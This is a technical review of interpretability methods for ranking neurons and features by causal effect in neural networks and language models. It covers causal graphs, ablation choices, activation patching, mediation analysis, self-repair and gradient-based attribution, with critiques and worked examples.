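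To rank the filters, they used the version based on grid sizes. They set one filter at a time to zero in the regression equations for VGG19 and ordered the filters within each layer by the drop in accuracy. In the first layer, filters 15, 11 and 20 ranked as most important, and filters 8, 55 and 10 as least. They present this method as needing less computation than removing a component and retraining the network. But measuring a filter's causal effect in a trained network doesn't require retraining. VGG19 has about 5,500 filters, so zeroing each one in the network itself would take about 5,500 passes over the test images, which was feasible in 2018. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether filter 15 is important in VGG19 or only in the regression equations.

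### A map of layers from changes to the input

TRACER, the method in *Neural Networks Decoded*, masks parts of an image without changing anything inside the network. It records how every layer responds and compares the layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between inputs in one layer match those in another. TRACER merges neighbouring layers into one "causal node" if their CKA is above a threshold. It then links two nodes if they are adjacent or if any of their layers are similar enough. When the classifier AlexNet processed an image of a handwritten digit, TRACER reduced eight layer outputs to four nodes in a chain.

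AlexNet's layers already form a chain, and TRACER links adjacent nodes by definition, so only the grouping came from the data. Merging layers because they are highly similar is also risky. Suppose one layer outputs two unrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1. The next layer copies the first number and replaces the second with a new one that has the same variance but is uncorrelated with either. Under linear CKA, the simplest version, the two layers have a similarity of 0.9999, so TRACER would almost certainly merge them, even if the new number determines the classification.

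TRACER's best practical result is compression. The researchers used the redundancies it found to build a model with 0.06 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's 11.7 million, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 99.64% to 99.48%. This shows that AlexNet is much larger than the task requires, but it is weaker evidence that TRACER's map of the layers describes AlexNet's own computation, since a small model can reach the same accuracy in a different way. The researchers also disturbed the parts of the image that TRACER had marked as important and counted how often the prediction changed. That test evaluates the choice of pixels and doesn't use the map of layers.

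### Causal Concept Graphs

In March 2026, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, went further and inferred the arrows themselves from a language model's activations. They used GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, and three sets of questions. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require unstated intermediate steps, and LogiQA contains logic problems. They built a separate graph for each dataset from 300 examples, as follows:

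1. Record the residual stream at layer 12 and average it over the tokens of the prompt. This gives 1,024 numbers per example.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few active features, each of which is a direction in activation space. It has 256 features, and exactly 13 are active on each example.
3. Keep the 64 features that are active most often.
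4. Fit a graph in which each feature is a weighted sum of the others, with penalties for large weights and for cycles.

Meherab and colleagues attribute the penalty on cycles to DAGMA, but the formula they give is the trace expression from NOTEARS, an earlier algorithm. Their graphs have 226 arrows for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA. They describe these graphs as sparse, with arrows in about 6% of the entries of a 64-by-64 table. But an acyclic graph can fill at most just under half of that table, so the graphs contain 11% to 13% of the possible arrows.

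The graphs were evaluated with a new metric, the Causal Fidelity Score. It takes the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows and pairs each with a randomly chosen feature. A feature's effect, Δ, measures how much setting it to zero changes the features its arrows point to. The score is the average ratio of the selected feature's Δ to the random feature's Δ, with each ratio capped at 10. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the graph picks features no better than chance.

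| Dataset | Causal Concept Graphs | "ROME-style" baseline | Largest activations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5.73 | 3.49 | 2.55 | 1.03 |
| StrategyQA | 5.46 | 3.21 | 2.40 | 1.03 |
| LogiQA | 5.77 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 1.03 |
| Average | 5.65 | 3.38 | 2.48 | 1.03 |

They repeated the procedure with five random seeds, and the advantage over each baseline was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). They conclude that the graph finds features with a large causal reach, which activation size alone would miss.

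### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

The score doesn't involve any intervention in GPT-2. Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero in the table of recorded activations and recalculate the predictions of the fitted equations. Each prediction is a weighted sum, so removing feature i lowers the prediction for feature j by the activation of i times the weight w<sub>ij</sub> of the arrow between them. Added up over the examples and averaged over the arrows, this gives

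Δ<sub>i</sub> = (total activation of feature i) × (average weight of its outgoing arrows)

where only weights above 0.01 count as arrows. Anyone with the recorded activations could calculate this after deleting GPT-2. The result would be the same for any model that produced the same activations, including one in which these features had no influence on anything. The formula also suggests why two of the baselines beat random choice. Features with large or highly variable activations tend to have a large total activation, and the total activation is one of the two factors in Δ.

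Meherab and colleagues' choice of features inflates the score further. They select features with many outgoing arrows, and a feature with no outgoing arrows automatically has a Δ of zero. They acknowledge that the random features often have no outgoing arrows, so many of the ratios reach the cap of 10. Suppose this happens in 52% of the pairs, and that in the other 48% the selected feature has exactly the same effect as the random one. The score is then 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 5.68, close to the reported average, even though the selected features are no stronger than the random features that have arrows.

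They argue that the cap makes the reported score a lower bound. But they also suggest a cleaner test, in which the random features must have at least one outgoing arrow. This would remove most of the tens and could lower the score considerably. In the example, the score would fall to 1.

The random baseline is puzzling too. Under the assumptions of the same example, choosing both features at random would give a score of about 2.7, because a feature with arrows is often paired with one that has none. The reported value is 1.032 ± 0.034 on all three datasets, even though their graphs differ. The baseline may come from a different calculation than the other scores.

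The "ROME-style" baseline is named after a study of how language models store facts. The original procedure intervenes on the model by corrupting the prompt and then restoring activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. The baseline only ranks features by the variance of their activations, which Meherab and colleagues list as a limitation, so beating it is no evidence of an improvement over the original procedure.

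A better score wouldn't make the arrows correct, because all 64 features come from the same layer. The autoencoder computes them in parallel from one vector. Removing one of them from GPT-2's residual stream at layer 12 can change later layers, but not the other 63 features. Averaging over the tokens makes no difference, since information that moves from one token to another after layer 12 arrives in a later layer. A correct graph of GPT-2's computation would therefore have no arrows between these features. The correlations between them come from shared causes in earlier layers. They may also come from the autoencoder, which allows only 13 features to be active at a time, so one feature can keep another from being active.

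There is also no test on new data, because the same 300 examples from each dataset are used to train the autoencoder, fit the graph and compute the score. The autoencoder has more than half a million weights and the graph has about 4,000, so both could easily overfit those examples. Repeating the fit with different random seeds tests whether the procedure gives similar results each time, but not whether the graph would hold for other questions. The small p-values don't show that either, because all 15 runs reuse the same three sets of examples.

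The LogiQA result is also hard to interpret because GPT-2 may have had almost nothing to deduce from. Meherab and colleagues report that the LogiQA prompts were close to zero words long, because the dataset keeps the context in separate fields. LogiQA still received the highest score, which they relate to its cleaner deductive structure.

The 64 features may still matter to GPT-2's answers. The experiments provide no evidence either way.

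### How to test the graph inside GPT-2

Interventions in the model could settle whether the graph picks out important features. A researcher would run GPT-2 on new questions and subtract one feature's contribution (its activation times its direction) from the residual stream at layer 12 for every token. The remaining layers would run as usual, and the effect would be the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. The researcher would do the same for random features with similar activation sizes. If removing the graph's top 20 features one at a time lowers the log-probability no more than removing the random ones, the graph is not useful for ranking features. Testing all 64 features on 300 questions would take 19,200 short runs, which would probably take minutes on the graphics card that Meherab and colleagues used.

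Testing the arrows requires features from at least two layers, say 12 and 18. The researcher would fit a graph between the layers, remove a feature A at layer 12, and check whether a feature B at layer 18 changes by the amount that the arrow from A to B predicts. They would then repeat the test on pairs of features that are equally correlated but have no arrow. If the layer 18 feature changes just as much in those pairs, the arrows are no better than correlations for predicting the effect of removing a feature.

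### Studies that come closer

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) carries out part of this test. It selects the most active sparse autoencoder features in each layer and connects features in neighbouring layers if their activations rise and fall together over the tokens of a prompt. It discards features that are active more than 1% of the time and splits the rest of the graph into connected groups. It tests a group by setting all its features to zero while the language model is running and measuring how the next-token probabilities change. For the word "love" in different languages, the top three groups for each language consistently corresponded to either the word or the language.

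These interventions are done on the language model itself, so they are much better evidence than a calculation in fitted equations. But they don't test the arrows inside each group, because zeroing every feature in a group has the same effect no matter how the graph connects those features. The experiment could succeed even if most of the individual arrows were wrong.

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) presents a method that learns hidden concepts from a language model's activations, along with the delayed and same-time-step links between them. The paper proves that the data determine this structure under certain assumptions, and the method recovered the known structure of synthetic data. It also found patterns in a real language model's activations that the researchers could interpret, but the paper mentions targeted interventions only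 as future work, and interpretable patterns can still include incorrect causal links.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains why good observational results can't replace interventions. Researchers often find the features behind a behaviour by checking which activations vary with it across ordinary prompts, and then use those features to change the model. According to the paper, the observations don't determine what such a change will do unless further assumptions restrict how the model can respond. In the five-neuron network, for example, h3 and h5 have identical activations but very different effects. The paper therefore tests a score of this kind against actual interventions. It covers only rankings of features, not arrows between them.

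As of October 2026, no published study appears to have inferred a graph from a language model's activations and then tested the graph's individual arrows by intervening in the model.

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) don't use activations. They have a language model label the concepts in a text and rewrite the text to change them. They then infer a graph that connects the concepts to the model's prediction, and check whether a variable's direct causes in the graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. This tests prediction but doesn't examine the model's internal computation.

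### NOTEARS on attention heads

Mechanistic Validity proposes running NOTEARS on attention heads and MLP blocks, and the resulting graph could at least be compared with an independent answer. One of the paper's two sample tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small by intervening in the model. The inferred graph would count as a success if turning it into the known circuit took fewer than five edits, each adding, deleting or reversing one arrow.

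The companion catalogue entry from Mechanistic Validity, *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery*, gives an example of an arrow that the graph should contain. In the known circuit, some heads suppress the name that appears twice and pass information to other heads, which copy the remaining name into the answer. According to the entry, finding this arrow wouldn't show whether one head directly affects the other or only helps to predict it.

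It is less clear what would count as a failure. If NOTEARS returns a dense graph, that is a sign of spurious arrows according to one entry, and a sign that the known circuit may be too simple according to the other. Extra arrows may be undiscovered connections, and connections missing from the graph may be indirect. Anyone running the comparison would need to decide in advance which results count against the method.

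They would also need more data than the 40 prompts in the sample command. GPT-2 Small has 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks). With one row of data per prompt, a weighted sum of the other 155 components can usually reproduce any one component's 40 values exactly, and in infinitely many ways, so the penalty on large weights would largely determine which arrows appear. NOTEARS also needs one number per variable, but a head outputs a vector. The user would have to summarise each head's output first and could lose the information that the next head uses.

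Neither entry includes results for NOTEARS, and the PC script was still a placeholder in May 2026. No other researchers appear to have published results for this comparison.

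## Experiments that change one neuron at a time

A researcher who only wants a ranking can skip the causal graph and intervene in the network from the start. The standard experiment goes like this:

1. Choose inputs on which the model shows the behaviour, for instance 100 prompts with known answers.
2. Choose an output measure, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.
3. Choose the value that will replace a neuron's activation.
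4. Run the model normally on each input and record the measure.
5. Run it again with one neuron overwritten, letting everything downstream recompute.
6. Subtract the second result from the first and average over the inputs.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for every neuron, then sort.

If m(u) is the measure on input u, and v is the replacement value, the score of neuron n is

effect(n) = average over u of [m(u) − m(u; n ← v)]

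Step 5 takes one run per neuron per input. Testing 524,288 neurons on 100 prompts would take about 52 million runs, so researchers often approximate the scores from gradients or test only part of the model. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* tested only part of each model. It first zeroed whole attention heads, kept the one to nine heads per model that passed its checks, and then zeroed single coordinates of those heads' outputs on 120 test items.

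The instructions leave open some choices that can reorder the list. A neuron in a language model has a separate activation at every token, so the researcher has to decide at which tokens to overwrite it. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* zeroes a coordinate at every position, because a later layer could otherwise pick up its signal from an earlier token. The order also depends on the sorting rule. In the five-neuron network, h3 and h4 tie for first place when sorted by the absolute size of their effects, but sorting from most positive to most negative puts them at opposite ends.

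### The average causal effect

Zeroing tests only one alternative value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define a score that covers a neuron's whole range:

ACE(α) = E[y | do(x<sub>i</sub> = α)] − baseline

The first term is the average output when neuron x<sub>i</sub> is fixed at α and the other inputs vary as they normally do. The baseline is the average of that term over all values of α between the neuron's lowest and highest, each equally likely. The result is a curve with one effect for each value of α. The curve is flat at zero for a neuron that never changes the average output.

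They apply the formula only to input neurons, such as pixels, and treat all the hidden layers as one function from input to output. They also assume that input neurons don't cause one another. That is reasonable for pixels but fails for a recurrent network that feeds each output back in as the next input.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the function y = ab to argue for averaging over the other inputs. Integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up derivatives along a path from a reference input, credits a with about 3.5 at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100) when the reference is (2, 2). The difference reflects something real about the function, since raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100. They find the difference misleading because a is 3 both times, but averaging produces one general score that hides how the effect of a depends on b. Averaging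 can even hide an influence completely. In the XOR of two fair coin flips, changing either bit always flips the output, yet each bit has an average causal effect of zero.

The formula also works for hidden neurons if later neurons recompute after each intervention. In the five-neuron network, suppose the input x is 0 or 1 equally often. The average output is (1 + α)/2 when h1 is fixed at α, and 5α − 2 when h3 is fixed at α. At α = 1, the average causal effects are therefore 0.25 for h1, 2.5 for h3 and 0 for h5. This score still ranks h3 far above h1, but unlike zeroing, it distinguishes h1 from h5, which has no influence, because it includes the case where h1 is 1 and x is 0.

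### Mediation analysis and gender bias in GPT-2

Mediation analysis takes its replacement values from a second prompt. In the gender-bias experiments of Vig and colleagues, y is the ratio of the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun to that of the stereotypical one, and z is the neuron. With "nurse" as the original word and "man" as its replacement, the three effects are averages over prompts of:

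- total effect: y(man) / y(nurse) − 1
- direct effect: y(man, with z as under "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1
- indirect effect: y(nurse, with z as under "man") / y(nurse) − 1

The ranking uses the indirect effect. Dividing by y(nurse) is meant to control for large differences in y between prompts, but it gives the most stereotyped prompts the most weight. The "nurse" prompt has a total effect of about 92.6, but the effect would have been only 15.4 if the ratio had started at 0.8 instead of 0.14 and ended at the same value.

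Vig and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2 on 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. Their "neurons" are coordinates of each layer's output vector at the profession word, not hidden units of an MLP block. In GPT-2 Small, overwriting the top 4% of these coordinates together (roughly 400 out of 10,000) had as large an effect as overwriting all of them. Many of the coordinates outside the top 4% reduced the effect. Of the top coordinates, 57% were in the word embedding (the vector that represents the word before the first layer) and the first layer.

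The single-neuron scores add up to far less than the effect of changing every neuron at once:

| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | Effect of changing all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically. Part of the gap between the neurons' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects may come from the measure, because changes to a ratio multiply. If 400 neurons each raise the ratio by 1%, their separate effects sum to 4, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.01⁴⁰⁰, an effect of about 52. Vig and colleagues report that their findings hold under other measures, such as differences in probability, but those aren't additive either. Repeating the comparison with the logarithm of the ratio would show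 how much synergy is left.

The concentration in early layers also depends on the prompt and the model. In their conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". Only about 30 of the top 100 neurons in GPT-2 Small then came from the embedding and first layer, and the rest were spread over the next eight layers. In the longer paper, none of five models outside the GPT-2 family showed quite the same pattern by layer. In Transformer-XL, one of the five, the effects grew over the first third of the layers. The researchers had no compelling explanation for the differences.

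### What the replacement value asks

The usual replacement values correspond to different questions:

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the neuron outputs nothing? |
| Mean | What happens if it outputs its average value on every input? |
| Resampling | What happens if it responds to some other, randomly chosen input? |
| Patching | How much of the difference between two chosen prompts passes through it? |

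A neuron that outputs 5 on every input carries no information about the input and works like a constant in the next layer. Zeroing it can change the network's output a lot. The other three interventions can't change the output, because they replace 5 with 5.

Zeroing a neuron can also activate a part of the network that normally does nothing. Suppose a neuron's activation h is always between 4 and 6, and a later neuron computes max(0, 3 − h). The later neuron then always outputs 0. Setting h to 0 makes it output 3, so the experiment measures the effect of a pathway that the model never uses.

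A neuron's average can also be a value that it never produces. If h is always −1 or 1 and averages 0, a later layer that computes the absolute value of h always gets 1, but replacing h with its average gives 0. Resampling uses only values that the neuron produces, but they may not match the values of the other neurons, as when one neuron responds to a French text while all the others respond to an English one. In a real model, zeroing and resampling can give conflicting results for the same 12 neurons.

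If the output measure is a weighted sum of activations, mean ablation also makes the average effect in step 6 zero for every neuron, however important. Replacing a neuron with its mean raises the measure on some inputs and lowers it on others, and these changes cancel. Measuring the probability of each prompt's own correct answer usually avoids this, because the same change in a neuron can help on one prompt and hurt on another.

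Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, replace a component with the constant that damages the model's performance least on average. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do less damage than the optimal one, and any remaining damage isn't due to a poor choice of constant. The method requires a separate optimisation for every component. In the five-neuron network, the best constant for h3 is 0.5, which leaves y wrong by 2.5 on both inputs, and the best constant for h1 is 0, which leaves y correct on both. So this method removes some artificial effects, but it doesn't reveal that h1 matters when h2 is missing.

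Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, show how much the replacement can matter. They worked with M-BERT, a multilingual model whose word vectors have 768 coordinates. Zeroing 50 coordinates associated with Spanish grammatical gender caused errors in 1% of the model's word predictions. Shifting the same 50 towards the opposite gender caused errors in 49%, and in 37% of all predictions the model produced the right word in the wrong gender.

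The zeroing result alone makes the 50 coordinates look unimportant. But the shift, like zeroing, gives them unnatural values. It moves the top-ranked coordinate by eight times the difference between its average values for the two genders, and lower-ranked coordinates by less. Smaller multiples caused fewer changes of gender. The experiment is good evidence that these coordinates can control gender, and weaker evidence that M-BERT relies on them to the same degree when it processes ordinary text.

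### Corrupted prompts and output measures

Activation patching needs a second, corrupted prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways to make one. For the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher can replace the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, or add random noise to the vectors that represent the words "Eiffel Tower". In both cases the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, runs it on the corrupted one, and then repeats the corrupted run with one clean activation copied in. If this restores "Paris", the component that produced the activation carries information that matters for the answer.

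They tested attention heads and MLP layers, not single neurons. In GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time gave a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but a much weaker one when they swapped its landmark for another. The noise peaks were two to five times as high as the swap peaks, depending on how many layers they restored. They don't dismiss the noise results as illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping words gave more concentrated effects than noise.

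The evidence that noise disrupts the model comes from indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Earlier research had found that one head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small helps by detecting the repeated name. With noise, patching this head appeared to make the model worse. Zhang and Nanda checked the head's attention and found that noise had largely stopped it from linking the two occurrences of the name. The patching score therefore measured the head's effect when its usual mechanism had broken down. They recommend swapping words instead, which keeps the corrupted prompt similar to ordinary ones.

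Patching single heads also missed much of the known circuit. Three heads copy the correct name into the answer, but Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of them with each kind of corruption, whether they scored heads by probability or by logits.

The direction of the patch also determines what the experiment tests. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore some of the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on the original. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* does both with attention heads. Its prompts contain a website's address record, followed by a question about the address or about something else. Copying a head's output from the unrelated question into the address question shows whether the answer about the address gets worse, and copying in the other direction shows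 whether the address becomes more likely even though the question doesn't ask for it.

For the output measure, Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between two logits, such as those for "Paris" and "Rome". They rescale it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

(patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

Ranking components by how much they change the probability of the right answer can miss those that push against it. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run. A component that raises its logit by 1 increases the probability to about 2.7%, a gain of 1.7 percentage points, while one that lowers the logit by 1 reduces the probability to about 0.4%, a loss of only 0.6 points. The two have equal and opposite effects on the logit difference, but the probability ranking places the harmful component well below the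 helpful one.

### Rankings from correlations

Correlations take much less compute to measure than effects, but a neuron can *encode* information that the rest of the model doesn't use, as h5 does in the five-neuron network.

Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways to rank neurons from recorded activations. The first uses the weights of a linear classifier that predicts a grammatical attribute from the activations. The second builds a set of neurons by repeatedly adding the one that most improves a Gaussian classifier. The third, Probeless, uses no classifier and ranks neurons by how much their average activations differ between, for example, past-tense and present-tense words. They tested the rankings on nine languages and three layers of M-BERT.

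Researchers had usually judged such rankings by how well a classifier could predict the attribute from the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that this method mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. In some cases, a strong classifier given a random or even a reversed ranking beat a weaker classifier given its own best neurons.

The researchers then shifted the values of the top-ranked neurons and counted how often M-BERT produced the right word with the wrong attribute. The bell-curve method, which had chosen the best small sets for prediction, usually came last in these interventions. For English tense at layer 2, it caused this error 26% of the time with 150 neurons, compared with 38% for Probeless with only 30 and 39% for the linear classifier with 60.

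This supports the distinction between encoded and used information, but it exaggerates the advantage of Probeless. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its average values, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. For an attribute with two values, Probeless therefore selects the neurons that the intervention moves the furthest. A fairer test would move every method's neurons by the same overall amount, or patch in their activations from real sentences.

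*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used real activations to study MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. An earlier project had asked the language model GPT-4 for roughly 300,000 short descriptions of these neurons, such as "years" or "words related to movement", and scored each one by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues checked whether the neurons with the highest scores for a concept actually carried it.

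One of their examples uses prompts of the form "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons carries the year, replacing its activations with those from the prompt with 2000 should make the model answer 2001. For each of several tasks, they ordered the neurons by GPT-4 score, by how selectively each neuron responded to words for the concept, or at random. They then patched the top 1% of neurons this way, then 6%, and so on up to 100%, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

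Selecting neurons by the correlation between their activations and words worked far better than selecting them by GPT-4 score, which did about as well as choosing at random. The GPT-4 scores beat random selection only for descriptions about numbers, and even there they did much worse than the correlations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is more than a thousand of the layer's 6,400 neurons. The researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

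The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used the words in the test prompts themselves. GPT-4's scores came from only ten excerpts of ordinary text per neuron, five chosen for high activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues show that a neuron that responds only to "2000" could get a perfect score with the overly broad description "2000 and 2001", because "2001" is unlikely to appear among five random excerpts. Their result is a good reason not to rank neurons by how well a description predicts their activations. It doesn't show how well correlations match effects measured one neuron at a time, because they patched neurons only in groups.

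*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* compares the two directly, in five models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It scores each coordinate of the selected heads by ablation and by information gain, which measures how much the coordinate's activation reveals about the type of prompt. The top-ranked coordinates were:

| Model | Top coordinate by ablation and by information gain |
|---|---|
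| Qwen3.5-4B | The same |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different coordinates |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different coordinates |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different coordinates |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads |

The two scores measure different things, which could explain why they disagree. Ablation measures how much a coordinate helps the model produce the right address. Information gain measures how well it distinguishes a question about a record from an ordinary one, such as an arithmetic problem. These prompts are so different that many coordinates may separate them almost perfectly, and chance may decide which one ranks first. The paper compares only the top-ranked coordinates, from a single run per model. Correlating the two full rankings would show whether the methods broadly agree and differ only on near-ties.

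The paper also reports a detector trained on the top coordinate from the ablation ranking to recognise prompts that ask for network information. In Qwen3-8B this detector was 53.9% accurate, barely better than chance, while a detector using the whole head reached 99.5%. But a detector tests what the coordinate encodes, so the poor result isn't evidence that the ablation ranking overstates the coordinate's effect on the answer.

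### When later layers compensate

Ablation can also underestimate a component's importance because the rest of the network may compensate for the change. McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer from a language model can cause a later layer to compensate for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

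Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer, and a later component B normally adds 1. When A is missing, B adds 3 instead. Removing A lowers their combined contribution from 4 to 3, so A's measured effect is 1. A third component that adds 1.5 and has no backup would rank above A, even though A contributes twice as much when the model runs normally.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation in several model families when they removed single attention heads while the models processed ordinary text. On average, it restored only part of the head's contribution. The amount varied a lot between prompts, and on some the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing the head increased the logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't lower every score by the same proportion, so no fixed correction can undo it.

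Some of the repair comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the components together contribute 23 towards the correct token and the stream has a size of 10, so the logit is 2.3. Removing a component that contributes 3 of the 23 would lower the logit to 2.0 if the size stayed at 10. But if the removal also shrinks the stream to a size of 9, the logit is 20/9, or about 2.22. The measured effect is then about 0.08 instead of 0.3, even if no later layer changes its output.

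Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract what a head writes. When the head is missing, these neurons counteract less, and the output moves back towards its original value.

Results from single neurons are harder to interpret. *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied whether GPT-2 XL prefers "he" after "Gary scared Anna because" and "she" after "Gary feared Anna because". The researchers ranked neurons by their approximate effect on half of the sentences, then changed the top neurons together and tested the model on the other half. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of the expected pronoun, which was 0.60 in the unmodified model.

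| Neurons changed | Set to zero | Activation doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Top 50 | 0.04 | 3.47 |
| Random 5 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Random 50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The top neurons clearly had more influence than random ones on new sentences, although the test used only 32 pairs, and a random neuron may hardly be active on these prompts. Doubling the top 50 added about five times as much to the output as zeroing them removed. The two amounts would be equal if the output responded in proportion to the activations. Self-repair might have reduced the effect of zeroing, but doubling might also have pushed the neurons to values at which later layers respond more strongly. Recording the later layers during both interventions could distinguish these explanations.

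Redundancy can produce the same low score without any repair, as with h1 and h2 in the five-neuron network. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* cites research on groups of neurons that carry the same fact, so the model can still recall it when any one of them is missing.

A researcher can check for self-repair by comparing a component's direct and total effects. A direct effect much larger than the total effect means that something downstream compensates for the component's removal. But ranking by direct effects would miss neurons that affect the output only through later neurons, and it would count the full direct effect of signals that later layers always erase.

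Researchers who want to delete neurons without harming the model need the total effect, including repairs, because the same repairs will happen after the deletion. If they want to explain how the model produced an answer, they need to know what each neuron contributed while the others were intact.

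## Estimating the effects of all neurons with gradients

Overwriting each neuron of a language model separately can take tens of millions of runs, even when each run overwrites a neuron at every token. Testing each token separately takes one run for every combination of neuron and token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such combinations in *AtP* for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

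To score every neuron, researchers usually estimate the effects from derivatives, which training software already computes efficiently. This lets them estimate the effect of changing each neuron without changing any of them.

### The first-order estimate

Let m(a) be the output measure when a neuron has activation a and everything downstream recomputes. The derivative dm/da is the slope of m at the neuron's normal activation. If m were a straight line, moving the activation from a to a′ would change the measure by the distance moved times the slope. For a curve, this is an approximation:

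m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · dm/da

For example, if a neuron outputs 2 and the slope is 0.3, replacing the 2 with 0.5 should change the measure by about −1.5 × 0.3 = −0.45. The formula omits terms that grow with the square and higher powers of the change in output, so it works best for small changes.

A single backward pass gives the slopes dm/da for all the neurons. It works from the output back to the input, using each layer's slopes to compute those of the layer before. The activations a come from an ordinary run, and the replacement values a′ come from a run on another prompt. Zeroing a neuron instead requires no second prompt, and its estimated effect (clean minus ablated) is a · dm/da.

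In the five-neuron network at x = 1, every activation is 1 and the slopes for h1 to h5 are 0, 0, 5, −5 and 0. The estimates therefore match the measured effects exactly and give the same misleading ranking.

### When the slope misleads

Suppose y = sigmoid(10h), an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. At h = 1 the output is 0.99995, and at h = 0 it is 0.5, so zeroing the neuron lowers y by about 0.50. But the curve is almost flat at h = 1, with a slope of about 0.0005, so the first-order estimate of the drop is also about 0.0005, roughly a thousand times too small. For the reverse change, from h = 0 to h = 1, the slope is 2.5, so the estimated rise is 2.5, five times the actual one.

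Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope along the path from one activation to the other:

m(a′) − m(a) = (a′ − a) · (average slope between a and a′)

This equation is exact, but software has to approximate the average from a limited number of points. In the example, using the midpoints of ten equal steps gives a drop of 0.50. The formula in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the end of each step instead. For the same example, those points are h = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the result is 0.375, which is a quarter too small.

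Following a separate path for every neuron takes more computation than the real intervention, because a path with ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes per neuron, while the intervention takes one forward pass. Practical versions save passes by changing many neurons at once. One version gradually changes the model's input from one prompt to the other, which changes all the neurons together. The resulting score no longer estimates the effect of changing one neuron alone.

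That can help detect redundant neurons. As x rises from 0 to 1 in the five-neuron network, the slope for h1 is 1 until x reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, because the minimum then caps the sum. So h1 and h2 each score 0.5, while h5 scores 0. Zeroing one neuron at a time misses this redundant pair. However, h3 and h4 still rank first, with scores of 5 and −5.

### Attribution patching and AtP*

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which is the first-order estimate with replacement values from a second prompt. Kramár and colleagues sort the neurons by this estimate and then run real interventions from the top of the list down. The interventions reveal overestimates, but a neuron with a large effect and a tiny estimate may be so far down the list that nobody tests it. Their variant, AtP*, corrects two causes of these underestimates.

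Gradient estimates can fail in attention. An attention head weights tokens with a function that, like the sigmoid, goes flat when one token already receives nearly all the weight. AtP* recomputes these weights exactly for each change to the vectors that determine them, and uses derivatives only for the rest of the model. This improves the scores of those vectors but doesn't change the scores of MLP neurons.

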